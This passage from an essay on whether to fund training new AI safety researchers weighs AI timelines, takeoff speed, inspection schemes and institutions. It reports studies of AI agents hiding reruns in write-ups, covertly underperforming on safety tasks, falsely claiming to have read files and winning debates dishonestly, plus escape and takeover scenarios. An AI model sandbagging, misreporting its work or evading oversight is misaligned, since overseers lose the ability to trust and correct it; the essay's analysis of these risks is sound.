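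Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The figure for Fable was 2% in the full report, Owen (2026). Both models had repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise the score. In its notes, Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups also presented old ideas as new. Someone who read only the write-ups would have thought the models had succeeded, and Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

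At least part of the models' problem was ordinary execution, which AI companies are working hard to improve. In the follow-up, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper in training, and showed signs of remembering its details. They did better but still fell short even when they knew the right idea, which a lack of research taste doesn't explain very well.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) separates the two skills more cleanly. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original studies' authors rejected both results, as the scarce-judgement argument predicts. Those authors knew their questions better than anyone, which makes them good judges, though they may also have been a little attached to their own way of answering. Two studies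 is also a very small sample.

In a larger sample, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and American national laboratories assessed 135 papers written by AI, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*. They found integrity defects in 114 (84%), and no paper met all of the criteria that scientists had set. Only three of the nine AI agents that wrote the papers produced any that passed the integrity review.

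OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, is more worrying because incompetence doesn't explain the result. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described as either capabilities research or safety research. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items under the capabilities description and about 10% under the safety description, and it didn't disclose that it was doing worse.

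The drop coincided with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap, so we can't assume other models behave this way. Still, the best argument I know for keeping human experts is that people who knew what the work should look like noticed something was wrong, while OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

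### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, checking results became much easier during 2026. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely used assumption that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the refutation came with a proof in Lean, so people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim they care about.

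Software verification is also becoming more automated. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic describes how it and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Experts once spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating system kernel.

This makes it less valuable to train people to check derivations, and favours training them to write definitions instead. One of Anthropic's examples is that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the software does what its users want.

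### Resolution's bet on senior researchers

Resolution aims to combine checks that take little effort with research judgment that few people have. Irving founded it with colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment. They think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and doubt that the AI companies' experiments will give good reason for confidence before then.

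Their plan uses both theory and experiment to catch false progress. In debate, for example, two AI systems are trained by arguing while a judge picks the winner. A theorist might prove, in a simplified model, that honest arguments win when both sides play as well as they can. If the proof fails, researchers can drop that version of debate without running a large experiment. If it succeeds, an experiment can test whether training ever gets the systems to play that way, because a safe outcome is useless if training can't reach it. Resolution has the slogan "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but accepts that its proofs will be about toy models and will always need testing.

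If the two filters failed independently and a false idea had a one in ten chance of getting past each, it would have a one in a hundred chance of getting past both. But a mistaken picture of how models learn could shape both the theorem and the experiment, which is the same problem as with the ten papers. Irving and Jacob Pfau, another of Resolution's founders, helped write the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so Resolution knows about this weakness. It says it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

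Somebody must also decide which theorems and experiments to try. Resolution thinks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that people learn to do it through long experience and intensive mentorship. It compares its approach to universities giving successful professors larger laboratories so that their taste guides more people's work, though at Resolution much of the extra labour would come from AI.

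Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution suggests that experienced researchers are scarce. According to Resolution, the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It says that a shortage of experienced researchers to found teams is one limit on how fast funders can spend money, and that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse.

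Resolution is the best-funded organisation that believes in the value of human research taste, but it doesn't plan to hire or develop people who still need substantial mentoring, and admits that this may reduce the opportunities open to them. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the alignment team at the AI Security Institute had been betting on field-building, and that Resolution is "pivoting more to the machines". Resolution would like somebody else to train these people, because it thinks new ideas will be especially valuable once AI can pursue them quickly, and it is talking to other organisations that focus on bringing people into the field.

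### Outside evaluators in the AI companies

AI companies have also started to give outside experts internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

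These agreements show that companies want outside experts now, whether for their skill or their credibility. Examining a company and reviewing alignment research by AI agents are somewhat different jobs, but both need people who can tell when a reassuring result is wrong. Earlier field-building helped make the agreements possible, since these organisations had to exist and have a reputation before a company could invite them in.

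The demand is mostly for people with experience. Irving says the AI Security Institute found it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones. New doctoral students won't relieve that shortage for years. Six people is also a small number, and a company that wants them in 2026 may no longer be looking for people like them by 2031.

### Whether AI will overtake the newcomers

Suppose a student starts in January 2027 and needs three years to become a reliable judge of alignment research. If AI becomes a better judge in mid-2029, the student will finish training too late, but if that doesn't happen until 2032, the student will have two or three useful years.

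Irving's own forecast is bad for the student, because he thinks the most likely outcome is full superintelligence within two or three years. He also thinks people overestimate how far AI's judgement lags behind its mathematics and coding. Companies can buy or generate data for fuzzier tasks, use models to criticise one another's answers, and learn from customers what their models still get wrong. Irving doubts the lag is as long as years, though he allows that the whole process could take ten years. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down.

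Resolution also plans to collect data on its experts' decisions so that models can develop better research taste. If that works, the scarcity of good taste that justifies hiring those experts won't last.

The tests above can't show how long it will last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Epoch's main test used models that their developers have since replaced. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the newest models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That result makes it hard to believe that AI has already overtaken good researchers, but it is weak evidence about 2029. Irving would like to see a graph of progress on tasks without checkable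 answers, but doesn't know where to find one.

A newcomer doesn't have to be better than AI to be useful, though. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10 of 100 serious errors, and a junior researcher catches half of those. Together they miss only five. But training tends to leave behind the errors that humans overlook, so the junior researcher might find only one of the ten. Researchers could measure now how much a weaker human reviewer adds to a stronger AI one by planting errors in papers. The answer would be more useful to field-builders than another forecast.

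Faster experiments might also speed up the training. A student who can finish 25 small projects in a year instead of five gets five times as many chances to predict which idea will work and check the prediction. But the student may also let the AI do the thinking and learn very little.

### AI reviewers and a handful of experts

Current AI agents aren't reliable enough to check automated safety research on their own. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with such false claims as in runs where they opened every file.

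Fixing this problem doesn't require a doctorate, because a simple program can log which files an agent opens. Other problems are much harder. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who ran experiments in which people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win by making an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater couldn't find the flaw, even while knowing there was one. The judge then had no good reason to reject the argument. Irving says there is still no good solution, and that any method in which AI systems supervise one another might run into the same problem once they exceed human ability.

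AI reviewers will probably do most of the routine checking, since people can't read that much. Resolution plans to have models check their work against models from a different family, which should reduce shared blind spots. Human experts would then handle the cases where the reviewers disagree and occasionally check cases where they all agree.

A small number of experts might be enough for that. In the example of the ten-week project, if AI took over half of the remaining judgement, one researcher could direct nearly 50 projects a year instead of 25. Wen and colleagues' nine agents also each needed only a short, vague starting direction. Experienced people can also come from other fields, such as the cryptographers at RESI and Daniel Murfet, a founder of Resolution who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. They may need a year or two to learn which definitions matter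 for AI, but they already know what a good definition looks like.

A few dozen excellent people could well be enough to choose research directions. Checking the research will probably take more people, because the amount of checking needed grows with the amount of research and the checkers have to be independent. The same person can't credibly design a company's safety method, inspect the result and then advise the government on whether to allow it.

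### Yudkowsky's doubt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that any of this will be enough. In August 2026 he debated Irving at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky said at the start that he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signaled with his hand that he strongly disagreed.

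If Yudkowsky is right, a new university centre wouldn't solve the problem, because it would be too much like the institutions we already have. Its graduates would make a doomed project somewhat more competent. They could also do harm if their approval persuaded a company or government that an unsafe system was safe.

Experts could still be valuable for raising objections. Resolution gives "We might need to yell" as one reason for staying independent of the AI companies, and intends to publish any evidence it finds that alignment is difficult. A reviewer who can show exactly why a safety assessment fails might help to justify a pause. This only matters if the people in charge listen, so Yudkowsky's view implies that experts with a public reputation would be more useful than able but unknown newcomers.

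Irving isn't especially optimistic either. He thinks the right time to slow AI development is now, or some time ago. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI to find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Someone with that view has good reason to want the best available judges in place when AI proposes a solution.

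### What it costs to train another expert

In the running example, suppose the six-year programme trains people to direct and check automated research, and that they become useful after three years. Good judgement may be extremely valuable in 2028, but the trainees won't be ready by then, and they contribute nothing if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2029. If it arrives between 2030 and 2032, suppose their work is worth 3. Under the forecast with a 50% chance of early arrival, the programme's score rises from 3.0 to 3.6, compared with 2.7 for the one-year project. Under the forecast with an 80% chance, the programme's score rises only from 1.0 to 1.3, compared with 3.5 for the one-year project. To match the one-year project under that forecast, the trainees' work in 2030 to 2032 would have to be worth 25, which is 2.5 times the value of the finished programme.

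Training also takes time from the experts who are scarce now. If AI makes a senior researcher's judgement five times as productive, each week of mentoring displaces five times as much research. Suppose a senior researcher spends a fifth of their time on mentoring, and each trainee afterwards does work worth half as much as the senior researcher's. The table shows when training that starts in January 2027 would have made up for the time it took.

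| Arrangement | Senior time spent | Paid back by |
|---|---|---|
| One doctoral student for three years | 0.6 years | Early 2031 |
| Four doctoral students who share the same mentoring time for three years | 0.6 years | Spring 2030 |
| One postdoctoral researcher for one year | 0.2 years | Mid-2028 |

Someone who expects AI to need human judgement until 2035 should be happy with any of these, but if they expect that need to end in 2029, only the postdoctoral researcher is worth the mentor's time. Resolution has asked how the field could create postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas. Under short timelines, funding those positions looks much better than funding a new doctoral programme.

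## Safety and governance work after the first transformative systems

Contrary to premise 3, a researcher who finishes training in 2030 could still contribute even if transformative AI arrives in 2029. A company could build the first transformative system years before most people use anything like it, and years before anyone builds a superintelligence. People would still have safety work to do in the meantime.

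### The first system, wide use and superintelligence

The first transformative system is the first one *able* to transform the world, but no system can do that on the day its training ends. For months, only a single company might be using it. Wide use comes when ordinary firms, hospitals, armies and ministries have reorganised their work around such systems. Superintelligence could come before or after wide use.

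How much society adapts to the first transformative systems before superintelligence arrives depends on takeoff speed. If superintelligence follows the first system within six months, it will arrive while many ministries are still deciding whether their staff may use that first system. If it takes 15 years, much of the economy will probably have changed, and people will have had years to see how these systems fail.

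Forecasters also track milestones on the way to the first system. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A company at that stage might still need people to choose its experiments. Even if it later automated all its research, hospitals and courts might operate much as before.

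Premise 3 therefore also requires that superintelligence quickly follow the first transformative system and then either take over or solve every problem that people would otherwise have worked on.

### Aligning each new generation

David Manheim, who works on AI risk, argued in 2023 that keeping human-level AI in check would leave the harder problem of superintelligence unsolved. He thought limited deployment, human oversight and new policies might control human-level systems for a decade or, optimistically, two. These measures would not be enough for superintelligence, so researchers would need to use that time to find better ones.

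*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, helps explain why the same safety methods might stop working on later systems. Human evaluators may no longer recognise bad behaviour. Developers can withdraw a faulty model today, but this fails if the model hides its aims until it has copied itself elsewhere. So with each new generation, somebody has to check whether the old methods still work, replace them if they don't, and decide whether the new system is safe to release.

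A decade or two looks generous after the forecasts of November 2026. AI might also do much of the research itself. When a commenter asked whether language models could speed up theoretical safety work, Manheim replied that AI able to do that would probably help capabilities research just as much, and that this would be a net loss. If so, help from AI won't remove the need for more alignment work and may shorten the time available for it.

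### Alignment by later developers

Even if the first developer aligns its system perfectly, others will soon build equally capable systems. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag for downloadable, open-weight models by finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as well as each one on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

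Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for hacking and related skills. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the frontier could be longer still.

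If the gap stays at about three months and a company releases the first transformative system in January 2028, anyone with enough chips could be running an equivalent by April. They could remove its safeguards, and no developer could recall the copies. Some people will probably misuse such a system deliberately. Soon after GPT-4 came out, somebody made a version called ChaosGPT with destructive aims.

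A three-month lead matters more in a fast takeoff. If AI makes research ten times faster, three months equals two and a half years at the old rate, so the leading system might be far enough ahead to defend people against the open one. In a slow takeoff, the two systems would be nearly equal in capability, and safety would depend on many developers, some of them careless. Safety researchers would need to make their methods cheap enough for those developers to use. Other people would have to prepare for failures, for example by stockpiling protective equipment and setting up systems to detect new pathogens.

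### Problems that an aligned superintelligence might not solve

MacAskill and Moorhouse list many problems besides alignment that people can't safely leave until superintelligence arrives. They consider a sceptic who thinks everything except alignment can wait, because a misaligned superintelligence will take over and no other preparation will matter, while people can ask an aligned one to solve their other problems. They agree that some work can wait. For instance, someone who searches for new drugs by hand today will achieve little once AI can search much faster.

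One task after the first transformative systems is preventing seizures of power. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Loyal AI systems could replace them well before anyone builds a superintelligence, and a takeover would be easier for a group that already holds some power than for an AI acting alone. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

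The United States and China could agree now that whichever country builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. The expected share is the same, so the preference depends on diminishing returns to a larger share. If, say, value rises with the square root of the share, the guarantee is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2, on a scale where having everything is worth 1. A country that has already won no longer faces the gamble, so it lacks this reason to sign.

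An agreement like this also needs verification. AI might make that easier, for example through monitoring that doesn't expose each country's other secrets. People would still have to negotiate what to monitor and decide how to respond to violations.

People must also decide how much authority and what rights to give AI systems. Political representation might seem fair if AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, but with one vote per copy, the systems that copied themselves fastest would have the most power.

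Human decision-makers may have very little time for this work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the events of the past century happen in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

Some of these problems call for fast work now rather than slow field-building. People have to agree on how to share power, and put safeguards against coups in place, before the decisive systems exist. Jurkovic could accept that without funding any doctorates. The better argument for a six-year programme is that some human processes stay slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that new treaties and institutions could take years even with superintelligent help. If people remain in charge, how well they decide will also depend partly on what they learned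 beforehand.

### A loss of control with no single failure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their civilisation without a coup, a broken treaty or any other event that they could notice and respond to. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today largely because they need people. Workers have received around 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so companies have to produce what people want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and mostly obey the law without coercion.

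Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all of this work. A company that insists on human decision-makers loses customers to one that doesn't. Wages shrink, and consumers' choices have less effect on what companies produce. The government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their income, and so comes to depend more on AI companies than on its citizens' work. The companies then lobby for looser rules. Officials rely on AI to draft and interpret the laws, which become too complicated for most people to challenge.

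Aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent this outcome, because it could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. Using one institution to protect another can make things worse. For example, generous public benefits might protect people from poverty while making them more dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

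Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to countries whose governments rely on oil revenue and have less need to answer to taxpayers. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive even when the government depends less on taxpayers. But Norway has always needed human workers, police and soldiers, so it doesn't fully test the argument.

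*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. A war or a voters' revolt could interrupt that progress. These scenarios are still a serious problem for premise 3, because the harm could begin with the first transformative systems and grow for decades.

Research on how people could gradually lose influence to AI suits slow institutions unusually well. Kulveit and colleagues want studies of how to measure human influence, limit AI's influence, strengthen human control and keep whole social systems aligned with what people want. That work needs economists, political scientists, sociologists and anthropologists, whom a university centre could bring together. The measurements should start early, because working out how much influence people have lost requires figures from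 before the loss.

### Decades of work or a few months

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives reasons to expect decades of safety work. They think AI will be as transformative as electricity, but they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them. Each stage limits how fast change can happen, so they expect the economic and social effects to take decades. They reject a fast takeoff and predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. On this view, transformative AI would increase the demand for people who know how to keep it safe.

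*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of a takeoff lasting months. In its scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had so far run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029.

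Both sides published new positions on 10 November 2026. Lifland and colleagues concluded that, if METR's estimates are right, AI is already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI does, but they also expect AI to keep improving quickly. They are starting a research organisation that will, among other things, test whether AI can automate AI research. They want society's resilience to AI's failures to become a central part of safety work, alongside alignment. In July, Narayanan (2026) had already written in *What will be left for us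 to work on?* that the expectation of slow change holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, breaks with past trends. This is a large exception, because the other side expects such a break in 2027.

The two sides are partly predicting different things. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI may discover drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. That is good evidence that medicine will change slowly, but the need for regulatory approval wouldn't slow down an AI system that had escaped from a company. Slow adoption therefore leaves decades for governance work only if somebody keeps the most capable systems under control throughout. AI may also improve very fast inside the companies while most other institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, thought it hard to find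 a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, but this might be one.

### An inspection scheme, year by year

An example shows how much takeoff speed matters for a single task. Suppose the first transformative system arrives in January 2028, and the United States and China agree to declare any training run that could produce a model better than the best one of that month. Each country's inspectors may then examine the other's declared runs and their safety tests. In January 2028, such a run needs 100,000 chips.

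The inspectors' job gets harder as algorithms improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year, and they assume it could fall by a factor of about 1,000 over a decade. If the full thousandfold reduction were still available in 2028, the smallest run that inspectors have to find would shrink from 100,000 chips to 100 in about 6.3 years. If AI made this research ten times faster, the same reduction would take seven and a half months.

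| Year | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | The smallest relevant run falls from 100,000 chips to 33,000. Inspectors visit a short list of huge data centres. | It falls to about 6,400 chips by April, 400 by July and 100 by mid-August. Superintelligence arrives by December. |
| 2029 | It falls to 11,000. A new American president decides whether to stay in the agreement. | AI systems do any inspecting that continues. If people are still in control, they decide whether to trust the results. |
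| 2030–2032 | It falls to about 400. Ordinary commercial data centres now count, so the scheme needs more inspectors and more member countries. | Human work continues only if people have kept some of it for themselves. |
| 2033 | It falls to about 140. Another presidential term begins, and new inspectors replace some of the first ones. | The same |
| 2034 | It reaches 100 in the spring. Visiting every site is hopeless, so the scheme has to track individual chips or find another method. | The same |

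In the slow column, the hardest years come last. A six-year programme starting in January 2027 would produce graduates just as the scheme needed new staff and a new method. They could also help persuade a new president to keep it.

In the fast column, almost everything depends on what people did before January 2028. The programme's students would be in their second year. A small team could have done more good in 2027 by drafting a threshold that tightens automatically, or by arguing that the scheme should track chips from the start. Inspections could also slow the takeoff if they led both countries to refuse dangerous runs, and the later work would then become useful again.

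Under premise 3 of the running example, the six-year programme is worth 0 if transformative AI arrives before 2033. But its graduates' later work might instead be worth 4 after an early arrival, provided takeoff is slow enough to leave them something to do. Under the forecast with a 10% chance of arrival after 2032, a 30% chance of such a slow takeoff adds 0.9 × 0.3 × 4, or about 1.1. That raises the programme's score from 1.0 to 2.1, compared with 3.5 for the one-year project. The chance of a slow takeoff would have to be about 69% for the programme to match the project.

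If the graduates' work were worth the full 10, a 28% chance would be enough. But people who expect AI very soon often expect a fast takeoff too, so they may think even 28% is too high. Using a value of 10 also means assuming that the graduates' skills will be as useful after transformative AI arrives as they would have been before.

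## Whether people trained now would still matter after that point

Even in a slow takeoff, the inspection scheme that needs new staff in 2033 might not hire any of the six-year programme's graduates, because by then AI systems may read data-centre records better and far more cheaply than any person. Much safety work could remain after the first transformative systems, but the graduates might have nothing to contribute to it.

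### The lost-or-solved dilemma

Critics argue that people's training will stop mattering once transformative AI arrives, because people will either lose control of AI or have AI that does the remaining work better than any graduate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a sceptic who uses this reasoning to postpone every problem except alignment. In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens (2026) makes a similar argument about people's jobs. Some animal advocates want experienced campaigners and policy experts to be ready when AI makes lab-grown meat cheap. Dickens replies that nobody will need those campaigners if AI is better at campaigning, or those experts if AI knows more about policy. The same argument seems to apply to safety researchers.

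The second half of the dilemma depends on what "aligned" means. An AI that worked out what was right and reliably did it might need no human help. Most alignment research, however, aims to build AI that does what its operators want. The operators would still have to decide what to ask for, and a president could get its help to stay in office for life. Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, doubts that conventional research will solve problems like this one, which weakens the case for a programme whose graduates mostly write papers.

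### Between losing control and solving everything

The dilemma also leaves out intermediate outcomes, such as developers only partly aligning their systems. An AI might be honest about chemistry, where its developers could check the answers, and evasive about the safety of its own successor. People could then leave chemistry to the AI but would still need human researchers to work on the successor's safety.

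Several groups might control comparable systems. Stephen Casper, who helped write the second International AI Safety Report, thinks this is likelier than one group taking over the world, because transformative technologies have consistently spread. Nuclear weapons might have let one country dominate the world in the 1940s, but no country did. He adds that nuclear weapons already do what their owners want, yet people are still in danger of nuclear war. He expects AI safety to be a "neverending, unsexy struggle" to build institutions that can check whoever has the technology. The danger could end sooner under a single regime, but Casper argues in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI* that such a regime would have to be exclusive, benevolent, stable and good at alignment, and that establishing it would be largely a governance problem.

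A commenter on Casper's post argued that AI much smarter than people would make today's institutional problems obsolete, because greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems. Greater intelligence can probably solve the problems that come from confusion or poor communication, but two governments with opposed interests could each get advice from such an AI and still be opposed. The commenter also expected the critical period to last at most a few decades, which is long enough for a whole career, though the forecasts of November 2026 suggest a much shorter period.

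Adoption might be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues. In 2032, for example, a hospital regulator might allow only systems it had approved in 2029, and people would have to do any work those systems couldn't.

AI might also surpass every expert before anyone has good reason to trust it. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes first automating the research that people can check, then using that research to help automate conceptual work safely. In the meantime, a person with known motives could be more useful than a more capable AI. But someone who can't follow the AI's reasoning can only check indirect evidence, such as who trained it and whether its past predictions came true.

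In the partly aligned and untrusted cases, experts are useful until people either learn to trust the AI or lose control of it. That could take one year or twenty. Competition between groups could last longer, but it would create more work for diplomats and regulators than for alignment researchers.

### Jobs that need a person

Some jobs require a person for reasons that have little to do with skill. Under present law, an AI system can't ratify a treaty or sit as a judge, however capable it becomes.

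| Reason to involve a person | Example | What field-building can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A minister signs the order that stops a training run | Candidates for office, though voters and governments choose who gets it |
| Accountability | An engineer loses a licence after approving an unsafe system | A professional body that can grant and withdraw licences |
| Legitimacy | Citizens accept a treaty because their representatives agreed to it | Very little |
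| The right to decide on values | A country votes on whether AI systems should own property | Public understanding, but everyone has this right without training |
| Judging whom to trust | An official must choose between two AI systems' conflicting advice | A good deal, but this is a skill, and AI may come to do it better |

Most field-building creates expertise, and AI weakens the need for human expertise faster than it weakens other reasons to keep people involved. A doctorate gives its holder no legal authority, and training more researchers doesn't make a decision more democratic. If a law required a licensed person to approve each new model, that person would stay employed because of the licence, and the training would matter only as a way to get it.

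A senior post can stay valuable after expertise has lost most of its value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that political terms usually last years and that replacing a chief executive can take months or longer. Whoever holds these posts when AI starts to improve very quickly may therefore keep them throughout that period. Officials also choose their advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. That is a poor way to find good advice, but it means a minister might keep an adviser they already trust even after AI knows more than the adviser does.

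Having a formal role in decisions doesn't guarantee influence over them. An inspector who has to approve hundreds of training runs and understands none of them will sign whatever the AI recommends, and will mainly serve to take the blame when something goes wrong. But if a crisis leaves only minutes to decide, an official who already understands AI can use them to weigh the decision instead of catching up. So training is most valuable for people who will have authority anyway. A short course for civil servants would reach more of them, and sooner, than a doctoral programme.

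### If little of today's world carries over

Dickens thinks the only plausible futures are that AI progress slows down or that superintelligence changes the world so radically that current plans are useless. Even if AI never surpassed a 99th-percentile human, Dickens would expect nearly 100% unemployment and probably the end of the current political and economic order. Some advocates say they assume that institutions stay the same only because this makes the future easier to analyse. Dickens answers that assuming no change is itself a bad prediction.

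Lewis Bollard, who funds work on farm animal welfare, disagrees about how much will change. In an interview quoted in *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, he says that cultural and political barriers to meat alternatives would remain even if AGI invented excellent ones. A commenter on Dickens's post similarly says that many people find lab-grown meat gross, and might continue to if an aligned AI left them free to choose. If they are right, people who can win over voters or parliaments could be useful for longer than people who can run experiments.

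Another commenter, titotal, doubts that anyone can predict which technologies will arrive. A future with powerful computers in people's pockets and no human spaceflight beyond the moon would have baffled someone in 1965. James Özden concluded that if the future is as strange as Dickens expects, advocates probably can't influence it predictably, so most of their impact lies in futures that are less strange or further away. That is a reasonable way to choose between plans, but it doesn't make the less strange futures any more likely. A planner still has to multiply a plan's value by the chance that it will apply.

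Dickens accepts that people should also plan for a slowdown. A six-year programme could do well in that future, but only because transformative AI would arrive late, not because its graduates would be useful afterwards.

### Institutions that outlast what their founders knew

Dickens illustrates radical change with a thought experiment by Daniel Kokotajlo, in which an English person lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences the 500 years as five. Railways, telephones and aeroplanes all arrive in the fourth year. Nearly everything this person learned in 1520 would be useless by 2020.

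Some institutions did much better. Henry VIII gave London's College of Physicians its charter in 1518, and the college still examines doctors, although a physician from 1520 would know almost nothing that a modern doctor needs. The college survived because each generation of members could replace what it taught. It lost some of its power in 1858, when Parliament gave a separate council the job of registering doctors.

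A professional body for AI safety could similarly outlast its founders' knowledge, but it wouldn't have 500 years to adapt. If the same amount of change took five years, the people in charge at the start would still be there at the end and would have to change their own minds. A body that can revise its rules every few months has a better chance of staying useful than one that meets once a year.

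A more recent case is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming territory on the moon or other planets. It took effect before anyone had walked on the moon, and it survived the collapse of the Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the treaty has lasted nearly 60 years effectively unchanged. The essay predicts major new agreements on space by around 2027 and suggests that the norms they set could last into an intelligence explosion and beyond.

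But the treaty has never faced a hard test, because no country could have profited much from claiming a planet. AI-driven industry might make resources in space so valuable that the first country to seize them could dominate the rest. Both the treaty and the College of Physicians also survived in a world where governments needed people's cooperation, and transformative AI could remove that need. These two examples also leave out institutions that failed, such as the League of Nations, which did not outlast the Second World War.

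Advanced AI could also make institutions last longer than any before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI systems could enforce a treaty indefinitely, or preserve a regime's values by copying them exactly, much as people copy a constitution or scripture. Whoever held power would decide what to preserve, so a bad rule could last as long as a good one. The essay also suggests that norms about how AI systems should behave could carry over to superintelligent advisers. These norms could matter a great deal if, for example, they led an adviser to refuse to help a politician rig an election.

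Dickens suggests assuming that the first superintelligence becomes a world government and acts on values written in its constitution. Dickens considers this unlikely, but more likely than politics staying the same. In that future, the few pages of that constitution would matter more than all the people trained beforehand. Writing them is urgent, and most of the work can't wait for a six-year programme to finish.

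### When to stop entering technical safety research

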